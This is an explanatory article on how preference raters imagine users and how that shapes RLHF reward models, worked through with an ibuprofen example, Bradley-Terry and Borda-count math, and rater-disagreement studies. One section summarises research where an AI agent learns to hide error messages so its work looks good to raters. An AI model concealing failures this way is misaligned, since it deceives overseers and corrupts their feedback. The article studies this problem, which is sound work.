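# Cognitive interviewing methods for checking what human raters imagine during preference labeling

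## What raters are asked to judge, and what they must fill in

Cognitive interviewing tests draft questions before large numbers of people have to answer them. A researcher gives someone the questions and collects what that person says about how they understood and answered them. The person may think aloud while answering or reply to follow-up questions afterwards. Survey researchers have used the method since the 1980s because two people can interpret a question differently and still choose the same answer, which a tally of answers does not reveal.

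Companies that build AI chat systems pay people to read a prompt with two responses and record which response is better, and these answers may have the same fault. The people are called raters (many papers write "annotator" or "labeler"), the prompt with its two responses is a comparison, and the recorded choice is a preference label. The prompt is often a line or two typed by a stranger, so to choose the better response, a rater may have to make assumptions about who typed it, in what situation, and how much harm a bad answer would do. No published study appears to have asked preference raters what they assume. The available sources are a handful of instructions that developers have released and a long record of research on how people answer surveys.

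### From a comparison to a trained model

Developers use preference labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on example responses that contractors had written, then took three more steps.

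In the first step, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

In the second step, the developers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response as input and returns a score. They fitted it so that the difference between two scores predicts the raters' choice. For a prompt *x* and responses *A* and *B* with scores *r*, the predicted probability is

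$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

This formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices raters recorded. The formula includes the prompt and the responses but not the person the rater had in mind.

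In the third step, the language model responded to prompts from another set of about 31,000. The reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. No human judged the responses in this step, so anything raters had routinely assumed about users could reach the finished model through the scores.

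Developers no longer rely only on human labels. Where software can check an answer, as in mathematics or programming, they can reward correctness directly, and many teams have an AI model compare responses. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. But Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (July 2026) still lists human-preference data among the post-training data of the Gemini 3 Pro family. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 raters, released by the chip company NVIDIA. They argue that many qualities of a response, such as the pacing of a story, still can't be checked automatically.

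Some labels come from users themselves, as when a chat application shows its user two responses and asks which is better. That user knows who is asking and why. Paid raters mostly judge prompts that someone else wrote. Lambert reports a question inspired by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, about whether people who label responses to their own prompts would reward flattery. Having someone else label the responses may guard against that, but the rater then has to guess who is asking and why.

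### A question about ibuprofen

In an invented example, a rater has to make this guess while comparing two responses to the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen for a cold?" Response A says yes and gives the usual dose. Response B first asks whether the person has kidney disease or is pregnant.

Some raters will picture a healthy adult with a blocked nose. A is better for that person because it answers the question, while B delays the answer to address conditions the person does not have. Other raters will picture someone with kidney disease, which ibuprofen can worsen, or someone in the later months of pregnancy, when doctors advise against taking it. B is better for these patients, and A could harm them. Both groups of raters may know the same pharmacology and care equally about safety.

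In such a case, the rater fills in an imagined scenario with three parts. The user is the person asking, such as a healthy thirty-year-old or a woman seven months pregnant. The context is the situation in which they ask, such as whether they have a pharmacist at hand or are alone at midnight, and whether they have already taken another painkiller. The stakes are what the user stands to lose or gain from the response, which amount to a minute's delay for the healthy adult but include her child's health for the pregnant woman. The parts can vary separately, so two raters who both picture a healthy adult may still disagree because one imagines that the adult will take double the dose.

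### What raters learn about the user

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to "do their best to infer the intent of the user" and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They acknowledged that raters, who had not written the prompts, might infer an intention the user never had. Early in the project they had raters mark responses as potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it "required too much speculation about how the outputs would ultimately be used". They replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether a response would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant.

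The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published in full are from their final evaluations, in which raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. When labeling the training data, raters had been told to put helpfulness first. The evaluation instructions told raters that "a user" had submitted the task, but nothing about that user. Raters were to reward a response for "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Medical advice is on a short list of "high stakes" domains, in which raters were not to prefer a much more helpful response if it was slightly less safe. If two responses were similarly helpful but harmful in different ways, raters were to ask which was more likely to harm an end user, and to record a tie if the task did not make this clear. In borderline cases, they were also to consider "which output would you rather receive from a customer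 assistant".

In the ibuprofen comparison, the medical domain makes caution matter more, which favors B. But whether A is less safe than B depends on who is asking, and the last test encourages raters to put themselves in the user's place. A healthy 25-year-old rater who does so is picturing a user who is also young and healthy. Three quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered a survey about themselves were under 35.

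All 19 raters who answered that survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet the training raters as a group agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. They may have differed because they imagined different scenarios, but also because of taste, error or responses of nearly equal quality. Still, these figures show why a question such as "Were the instructions clear?" is a poor check, since a rater who has filled a gap without noticing it will say yes.

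The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* are longer and more recent, but they contain hardly more about the user. A perfectly helpful response is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A rule on responses in the wrong language allows raters to assume that the user is fluent in English. When a question is ambiguous, raters should generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty, and in some situations they may treat a clarifying question as the best response. But they must not mark a response down for overlooking an ambiguity if it is clear and follows "a natural interpretation of the prompt". The two groups of raters would disagree about whether "Can I take ibuprofen?" has one natural interpretation.

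In practice the ibuprofen prompt would never reach that point, because Wang and colleagues had raters flag and skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This rule removes some of the highest-stakes prompts, but it doesn't cover requests to soften an email to a manager or explain a contract clause to a beginner, where the right response also depends on who is asking.

The written reasons in that dataset would also tell a researcher little about the scenarios raters imagined. Raters had to justify each preference in one or two sentences, open with a set phrase naming the better response, and avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". These rules leave a rater little room to write "I assumed she was pregnant". Some of the disagreement was also removed when the data was cleaned. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three labels that were closest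 together. If even those three were far apart, they discarded the comparison, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. They do not discuss a third explanation, that raters had judged the responses with different people in mind. The high agreement they report (0.89 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) covers only the labels that remained after this filtering.

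Other recent studies narrow the gap in different ways. In *Too Good to Be Real* (2026), a hundred university students compared answers to questions from an online platform, and one item read "Which answer would you prefer to like or endorse?" A rater can answer that without imagining anyone else. *PADMÉ* (2026), a study of tools for evaluating AI agents, had raters judge each pair of conversations on one named criterion and ignore everything else. Raters could click buttons to open background documents, which were closed by default, and they were told that most pairs would not require them. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) prints the guideline with the fullest description of a user. Its raters scored a shopping chatbot's responses from 1 to 5, and before scoring each dialogue they had to read a profile of a fictitious customer, including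 demographic details and preferences. These raters scored single responses rather than comparing them, but the task shows that a developer can describe the user instead of leaving the rater to invent one.

### Where a scenario enters the answer

In 2000, Roger Tourangeau and colleagues set out what is now survey researchers' standard account of the four steps between reading a question and ticking a box. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter use it to think about labeling in *Position* (2024), a paper addressed to machine learning researchers. The right-hand column below applies the four steps to the ibuprofen comparison.

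| Step | A survey respondent | A rater with the ibuprofen comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | understands the question and the answer options | works out who "I" is and what "better" is supposed to mean |
| Retrieval | searches memory for relevant information | recalls facts about ibuprofen, and people who have taken it |
| Integration | combines the information into an answer | weighs a quick reply against the chance of harm |
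| Mapping | fits the answer onto the options provided | turns "B, but only just" into "slightly better" |

Comprehension is the most obvious stage at which a rater might imagine a scenario, because the rater cannot tell from the prompt alone who "I" is. Retrieval can also supply a scenario. A rater whose father has kidney failure will think of him sooner than other raters will think of any patient with the disease. During integration, the stakes in the imagined scenario then determine how much weight the rater gives a small risk.

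People do not always take the steps in order. Eckman and colleagues point out that reading the answer options can lead a respondent to reinterpret the question or think of new information. The responses in a preference comparison may have the same effect. Response B names two medical conditions, so a rater who first imagined a healthy adult may switch to a pregnant woman after reading it, and would not have done so if B had asked about allergies. If this happens often, part of what looks like the rater's own assumption comes from the responses.

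A rater may also picture nobody. Survey respondents often settle for the first acceptable answer instead of working through all four steps, which researchers call satisficing. They tend to skip instructions and seldom click on a definition, especially if they believe they already know the term, so raters may well not open documents behind closed buttons. A hurried rater might choose A simply because it answers the question. An interviewer who assumed that every label had a scenario behind it could easily prompt that rater to make one up.

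### How far labeling resembles a survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter base their argument on the similarity between labeling tasks and web surveys. Both show a person some text and a set of closed options. Their example of a labeling task is the InstructGPT interface. Both kinds of data collection also require answers that accurately capture the person's judgment, and participants who represent the relevant population.

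They acknowledge several differences between surveys and labeling. A survey asks a respondent many different questions, whereas a rater repeats much the same task, often until they choose to stop. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labeling tasks mostly ask about some outside object, although human feedback often seeks personal opinions. A survey estimates a figure for a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance, while developers collect labels to train a model to predict labels for cases nobody has judged.

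The second of these differences matters most for imagined scenarios. Someone who answers a survey question about her own health insurance knows who "you" is, but a rater who judges the ibuprofen responses has to assess how well each one would serve a person she has never met. Survey research on questions about oneself may therefore understate how much a rater has to fill in.

Experiments suggest that findings about survey design carry over to labeling, but they tested tasks other than preference labeling. Kern and colleagues (2023) had people label tweets as hate speech or offensive language and randomly assigned them to different versions of the screen. Splitting the two judgments across separate screens produced more labels of both kinds, as survey researchers would expect. Course slides on the same line of work, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and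 Kreuter, 2026), report that across five designs, between 52% and 59% of labels were "offensive" and between 27% and 34% were "hate speech", depending only on the layout. Survey researchers have also long debated whether a "don't know" option gives people an easy way out, but that worry did not carry over when Beck and colleagues (2022) offered the option to half of their labelers, since fewer than 3% chose it. Survey research can therefore suggest what to test, but each result still needs checking on preference labels.

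One statistical way to follow this up is to treat a label as a measurement with error, as Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) do in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They divide the error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Imagined scenarios could contribute to all three. The ibuprofen prompt is a difficult item because it is open to several readings, a nurse may habitually picture patients, and a rater who has just judged a question about dialysis may briefly have kidneys in mind. The framework also allows for tasks in which the true label differs from rater to rater. This is closer to the ibuprofen case, but there the right choice varies with the patient, not the rater. The framework, which they tested on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, can estimate how much of the variation belongs to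 each part, but the labels contain no record of whom raters pictured.

Cognitive interviews could supply that record. Eckman and colleagues propose them in a short passage on testing instruments, but report no trial. They write that survey teams spend weeks or months drafting and revising questions until most people understand them the same way, and that such testing "could improve the instructions and prompts given to labelers". Two years later, in slides from May 2026, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter still listed protocols for pretesting labeling instruments among the things surveys have and machine learning lacks.

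## How differing imagined scenarios change a reward model

Suppose that 60% of the raters in the ibuprofen example picture a healthy adult, 40% picture a patient at risk, and each rater chooses the response that is better for the person they picture. Response A gives the usual dose, and response B first asks about kidney disease and pregnancy. In this invented example, A is worth 1 for the healthy adult and −5 for the patient at risk. B is worth 0.8 for both because of the delay.

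| Imagined user | Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | 60% | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Patient at risk | 40% | −5 | 0.8 | B |
| Average over raters | | −1.4 | 0.8 | |

A wins 60% of the labels. If *P* is the share of labels that A wins, solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the gap between the two scores gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The reward model therefore scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the training that follows pushes the AI system toward A. But averaged over the raters' scenarios, A is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4, which is 2.2 less than B. The −5 never enters the reward model's calculation because raters record only which response they prefer. A rater who expects A to cause kidney failure and a rater who expects a mild stomach ache both record "B".

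Training approaches the figure of 0.41 as the number of labels grows without limit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the observed ones. With only two responses, some pair of scores always matches the observed probabilities exactly. Developers usually collect only a few labels per comparison, so a real reward model's scores also depend on labels from similar prompts, and the gap for any one prompt may be larger or smaller than 0.41.

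### A vote among scenarios

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) present the general theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model "hidden context". Their cases include raters with different preferences, random misjudgments, and datasets that combine labels collected under different instructions. They also note that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may be labeling by different objectives. Their mathematics applies to imagined users as well, although they do not discuss that case.

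They write the value of a response *a* as *u(a, z)*, where *z* is the hidden context. Here *z* is the scenario a rater imagines. The reward model receives *a* but not *z*. The probability that raters prefer *a* to *b* is then

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[O(a,b,z)\right]$$

where *O* is 1 if *a* is worth more than *b* in scenario *z*, 0 if it is worth less, and ½ if they are equal. In other words, *p(a, b)* is the share of imagined scenarios in which *a* is better, counting each scenario as often as it occurs to raters.

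The Borda count of a response, *BC(a)*, is the average of *p(a, b)* over the other responses *b*. It is a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts:

$$r(a) > r(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b)$$

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. Otherwise, raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. Predicted wins rise with the score, so of any two responses, the one with more actual wins gets the higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score.

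With two responses, the Borda count follows the majority. Adding a third can change the outcome even if no rater changes their mind. If response C, "Ask a pharmacist", is added and is worth 0.5 to everyone, raters who picture a healthy adult rank the responses A, B, C, and those who picture a patient rank them B, C, A. A still beats B in 60% of labels and beats C in 60%, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A in 40% and C in 100%, so its count is 0.7, and the reward model now ranks B above A. A would have stayed ahead if C had made up less than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison.

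Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that collecting more labels does not remove this sensitivity. In one example, raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% of the sample reverses the order of the other two. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer option, and computed the Borda ranking under different mixes of options. Changing the mix could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. Their theorem covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model directly on the labels, so skipping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem.

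### When the ranking matches average value

Many developers would want the scores to follow expected utility, which is the value of a response averaged over scenarios, each weighted by its probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the ranking does so. Split the value of a response into its average and a deviation that depends on the scenario:

$$u(a,z) = \bar{u}(a) + \varepsilon(a)$$

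The learned ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if the deviations are independent across responses and all have the same distribution, provided the shape of that distribution meets a mild condition. This would be the case for a rater who misjudges each response by a random amount, drawn afresh each time from such a distribution.

The ibuprofen raters do not meet this condition. A's deviation is +2.4 when the rater pictures a healthy adult and −3.6 when the rater pictures a patient, while B's is always zero. Imagined scenarios will often violate the condition like this, because who is asking tends to matter most when one response is riskier than the other. The deviations are also unlikely to be independent, since a rater usually judges both responses with the same person in mind. The most valuable response can still rank first when the condition fails, as B did once C joined the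 comparison, but this is not guaranteed.

The Borda count can rank a less valuable response first even when the majority prefers the more valuable response in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses. The first is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest, the second is worth 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and the third is always worth 2. Their expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair the majority prefers the response with the higher expected utility. Yet the second response has the highest Borda count, because it beats the third in 90% of labels, while the first beats the third in only 60%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other head-to-head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the faults that preference learning inherits.

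Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not in general identify the order of expected utilities, so a better algorithm cannot always repair the ranking. In the ibuprofen example, suppose A is worth 0.7 to the patient instead of −5, perhaps because the risk is only mild discomfort. Every rater still makes the same choice and A still wins 60% of labels, but its expected utility is now 0.88, above B's 0.8. The ranking changes when the value to the patient crosses 0.5, and an algorithm cannot determine from the labels alone whether the value is above or below that point. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to raters who do not always make the same choice. If there are at least two responses and two types of rater, and the chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with its value, no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous labels.

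The Borda count replaces the value of a response with its rank among the responses in the same scenario, so a response that would badly harm the patient counts only as the worst response in that scenario. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as one that "favors breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support".

The Borda count ignores how strongly each rater prefers a response, which is not always a fault. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The warning applies even more to imagined users. If one rater in a hundred imagines a user for whom response A would be fatal and values it at −1,000, that rater alone lowers A's average by 10 points, however unlikely such a user is. The Borda count limits how much one such rater can change the result.

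### Imagined users and real users

Even a method that recovered the average of −1.4 would not settle which response is better, because that average uses the share of raters who picture a patient (40%), and the share of users who are patients may be quite different. If a share *q* of users are patients, A is worth (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−5), or 1 − 6*q*, on average. This is less than B's 0.8 when *q* is greater than 1/30.

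| Real users at risk | Value of A | Value of B | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.8 | A |
| 1 in 30 | 0.80 | 0.8 | equal |
| 1 in 10 | 0.40 | 0.8 | B |
| 4 in 10 (the raters' mix) | −1.4 | 0.8 | B |

In every row, the labels are the same and the reward model scores A higher by 0.41. If 1 user in 100 is at risk, the reward model is right and the average over the raters' scenarios is wrong. If 1 in 10 is at risk, the reverse is true. A developer therefore needs to know how valuable each response is to each kind of user and how common each kind is, but the labels contain neither piece of information. The developer might be able to estimate how common each kind is from health statistics or usage records, but not by asking more raters.

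Siththaranjan and colleagues introduce hidden context with the example of a company that asks high school students to rate the responses of the college admissions chatbot they use. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to afford college.

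In that case, the raters are the users, and the hidden context is a fact about them. Recruiting students who better represent the customers would correct the mix of raters, although the Borda count could still give the minority's large loss too little weight. When raters judge a stranger's prompt, better recruitment may not help, because even a perfectly representative sample of the public could have a mistaken idea of who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen.

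### The same split from differing tastes

A 60/40 split can also arise when raters imagine the same scenario but differ in taste. Suppose every rater pictures the same healthy adult. Sixty percent like a direct answer and value A at 1 and B at 0.8. The other 40% find A careless in tone and value it at 0.7, but also value B at 0.8. A wins 60% of the labels, and the reward model again scores it 0.41 higher than B.

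If raters disagree because they pictured different people, the developer could describe the user in the prompt or train the AI system to ask. If they disagree because their tastes differ, describing the user would change nothing, and the developer has to decide whether to follow the majority, average the ratings, or let users choose a style.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how little one can infer from a split of anonymous labels about why raters disagree. They consider raters who have stable but different preferences, raters who each waver, and raters who have no preference but must choose anyway. By their formulas, a 60/40 split is compatible with up to 80% of raters having no preference. At that maximum, the 80% divide evenly between A and B, and the other 20% all prefer A. The split could also occur if every rater had a firm view, or if every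 rater were equally undecided and chose A six times out of ten.

One proposed way to address part of the problem is to show each rater the same comparison twice. When raters split 60/40 on a comparison, two raters chosen at random disagree 48% of the time. If each rater also contradicts their own earlier label 48% of the time, they are all wavering to the same degree. If they never contradict themselves, the differences between them are stable. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference.

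Neither remedy separates raters' tastes from the scenarios they imagine. A nurse who always pictures patients and a rater who always dislikes a brisk tone will each repeat their first label. A rater who pictures a patient on Monday and a healthy adult on Tuesday will look indecisive.

### Errors about the response and errors about the user

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) assume that a user's prompt expresses only part of their intent, and that a rater comparing responses implicitly infers the intent from the prompt. They borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many preference labels are non-basic, since a doctor and a layperson may need different answers to the same medical question, and what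 counts as polite varies from place to place.

They then split the error in a reward model into a part about the responses and a part about the context. For a given prompt, let *p(z)* be the true probability of context *z*, and let $\Delta_z$ be the amount by which A is worth more than B in that context. The true overall gap, $\Delta$, is the average of $\Delta_z$ weighted by *p(z)*. A hat marks the model's estimate of each quantity. The error is

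$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \sum_z p(z)\,\Delta_z - \sum_z \hat{p}(z)\,\hat{\Delta}_z$$

Write $e_z$ for the model's error about the gap in context *z*, which is $\Delta_z - \hat{\Delta}_z$, and $d_z$ for its error about how likely that context is, which is $p(z) - \hat{p}(z)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p(z)\,\hat{\Delta}_z$ then gives

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \sum_z p(z)\,e_z + \sum_z d_z\,\hat{\Delta}_z$$

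The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$\left|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\right| \le \sum_z p(z)\,|e_z| + \sum_z |d_z|\,|\hat{\Delta}_z|$$

The first sum is the error in judging the responses when the context is known. The second is the error in judging which context applies, with each mistake weighted by how far apart the model rates the two responses in that context.

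In the ibuprofen example, A is worth 0.2 more than B to the healthy adult and 5.8 less to the patient. Suppose a model has both figures right but uses the raters' 40% as the share of patients, when the true share is 1%. The first sum is then zero, and the second is 0.2 × 0.39 + 5.8 × 0.39 = 2.34. The model puts A behind B by 2.2 when A is ahead by 0.14, and the whole error comes from misjudging who is asking. The patient's term makes up nearly all of this error because the difference between A and B is much larger for the patient.

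The inequality gives only an upper limit, which can be far too pessimistic. If A were better than B by the same amount for everyone, a wrong guess about the user would do no harm, but the second sum would still be positive. The derivation also assumes that the target is expected utility and that the model has some estimate of how likely each context is. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that a model never learns this estimate in standard training. They use the result to argue that annotation effort might be better spent specifying the context than ranking responses to ambiguous prompts, provided that a reward model can use that context well.

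Choosing how much detail to include in the context involves a trade-off. With no context, the error lies entirely in the first sum. If the context were detailed enough to identify the better response, the first sum would vanish, but inferring the context would be as hard as answering the prompt. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between these extremes.

### Raters who picture more than one person

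In the examples so far, each rater pictured one person. A rater may instead be unsure who is asking and weigh several possibilities, and Pitis and colleagues believe raters do this in most comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a theory of raters who weigh possibilities this way, but they are unsure about the AI system's work, which they cannot see, rather than about the user.

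In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and can hide the error messages. A rater who sees a clean log cannot tell whether the agent skipped a step or concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues describe the rater's guess as a belief *B(s | o)*, which is the probability the rater gives to a course of events *s* after observing *o*. The rater values what they see by averaging the value *G* over that belief:

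$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The probability that a rater prefers one observation to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages in place of scores. Standard training then gives a reward model that measures how good the agent's work looks to the rater. If raters are too trusting, the agent learns to hide its errors.

The same formula can describe a rater who is unsure about the user, with *s* as the user's situation, but it leads to very different labels for ibuprofen. Suppose every rater thinks there is a 60% chance that the user is a healthy adult and a 40% chance that the user is a patient. Each rater then values A at −1.4 and B at 0.8, so all of them choose B, as would any rater who gives the patient more than a 1 in 30 chance. When each rater pictured a single person, the same 60/40 split across raters gave A the majority. So it matters whether raters have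 one user in mind or several, and counting how many raters mention each kind of user would not show which they do.

Lang and colleagues prove that raters' values can remain ambiguous even when their beliefs are known exactly and labels are unlimited. If all raters weigh the two users 60/40, the labels at best reveal the weighted average gap between A and B, which is −2.2. Many pairs of gaps have that average, such as 0.2 and −5.8, or −2.2 and −2.2. When 1 user in 100 is at risk, the first pair favors A and the second favors B. Labels made under a different known mix of users would distinguish the two pairs.

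Where no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about raters' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values. This is encouraging because researchers will never know exactly what raters imagined. Lang and colleagues also tested the idea in four simulated cases. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced the best behavior in three, while standard training produced it in none. However, the raters were synthetic and their beliefs were known exactly.

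People do not hold a probability for every possible course of events, so in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe a belief as a short list of features that the rater thinks are present. In their example, evaluators praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If researchers know that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the praise to grasping. Similarly, if a rater chose "B" while picturing a pregnant woman, that choice is good evidence about what pregnant women need but poor evidence about what everyone else needs. Researchers can interpret the choice this way only if they have a record of whom the rater had in mind.

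### How much value the labels can lose

These results show that the ranking can go wrong, but not how much is lost when it does. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any AI system could achieve to the average value the trained system achieves. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. They put all values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap in value multiplied by a number *β*. People often choose the response they value less when *β* is low, but almost never when it is high.

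If each person labels one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

They also prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this number.

| *β* | No method can guarantee less than | The Borda count never exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss is small when raters are hesitant, because they hesitate more when less is at stake. If each rater in the ibuprofen example chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using the original values, those who picture a healthy adult see a gap of only 0.2 in A's favor and choose A 55% of the time. Those who picture a patient see a gap of 5.8 in B's favor and almost never choose A. A's share of the labels falls to 33%, and the reward model prefers B. A's share rises as raters become more decisive, and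 it reaches a majority again once the gaps are multiplied by about 8. However, hesitant raters give noisy labels, so a developer needs many more labels.

The construction behind the lower limit resembles the ibuprofen problem. A small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers any other response. The groups are sized so that every comparison comes out 50/50, so no method can identify the response the minority needs. These are worst cases, and ordinary examples can be much milder. On the 0 to 1 scale, choosing A over B for the raters' own mix of users gives a ratio of 1.61.

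The square of *D(β)* applies when developers can move the AI system as far as the scores suggest. But they usually keep it close to its starting point, as in InstructGPT. Gölz and colleagues show that under this constraint, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with *β*, and that it has no limit for some ways of pairing the responses. They also find that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in every setting they study. This method looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average.

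Standard training also loses little when the imagined scenarios hardly change the gap in value between the responses. Shirali and colleagues show that it approximates the average value well if this gap varies little across types of people. Raters may picture very different people asking for the capital of France, but the correct answer is better for all of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) covers systems that have information about which groups a user belongs to and can tailor their responses to those groups. With its method, the distortion for a group approaches 1 when its members share a favorite response. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everyone got the same mix of coffees. In the ibuprofen example, healthy adults and patients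 would each have a favorite response shared within their group, but the system would need information about which kind of user it was serving.

Experiments with actual reward models give some idea of how large the effect is, though none involved imagined users. Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Its scores agreed with the average value in 89.6% of test comparisons. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised the agreement to 93.9%.

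The damage was greater in an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who trained a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. They could measure the effect because they knew which instruction each label was based on. For data without such a record, they propose reward models that predict a range of values for each response.

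## Which disagreements between raters may come from differing scenarios

A researcher cannot tell from labels alone whether raters pictured different people or liked different styles, and has to ask them. Interviewing takes far longer than labeling, and a dataset may contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so the researcher needs a way to pick the few worth discussing. Studies of why raters disagree offer some indirect clues.

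### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. In HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated the difference between a rater's scores for two responses as that rater's preference. They used the full set of about 12,000 comparisons because the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the most disputed ones.

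A comparison is divergent if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref, 39% of comparisons were divergent, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Weighted kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, compared with the 0.89 that Wang and colleagues reported for their filtered labels. Filtering may therefore have removed many of the comparisons most useful for a researcher to discuss with raters.

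To find out why raters diverged, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divergent comparisons from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more comparisons from each dataset and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A comparison could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
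|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the prompts and responses, and several of those causes could hide differences in the scenarios raters imagined. They note that responses of differing complexity suit users with different backgrounds and goals. In one of their prompts, the user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants it explained. A rater who imagines a physics student may want the quantum mechanics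 included, while one who imagines a curious teenager may not.

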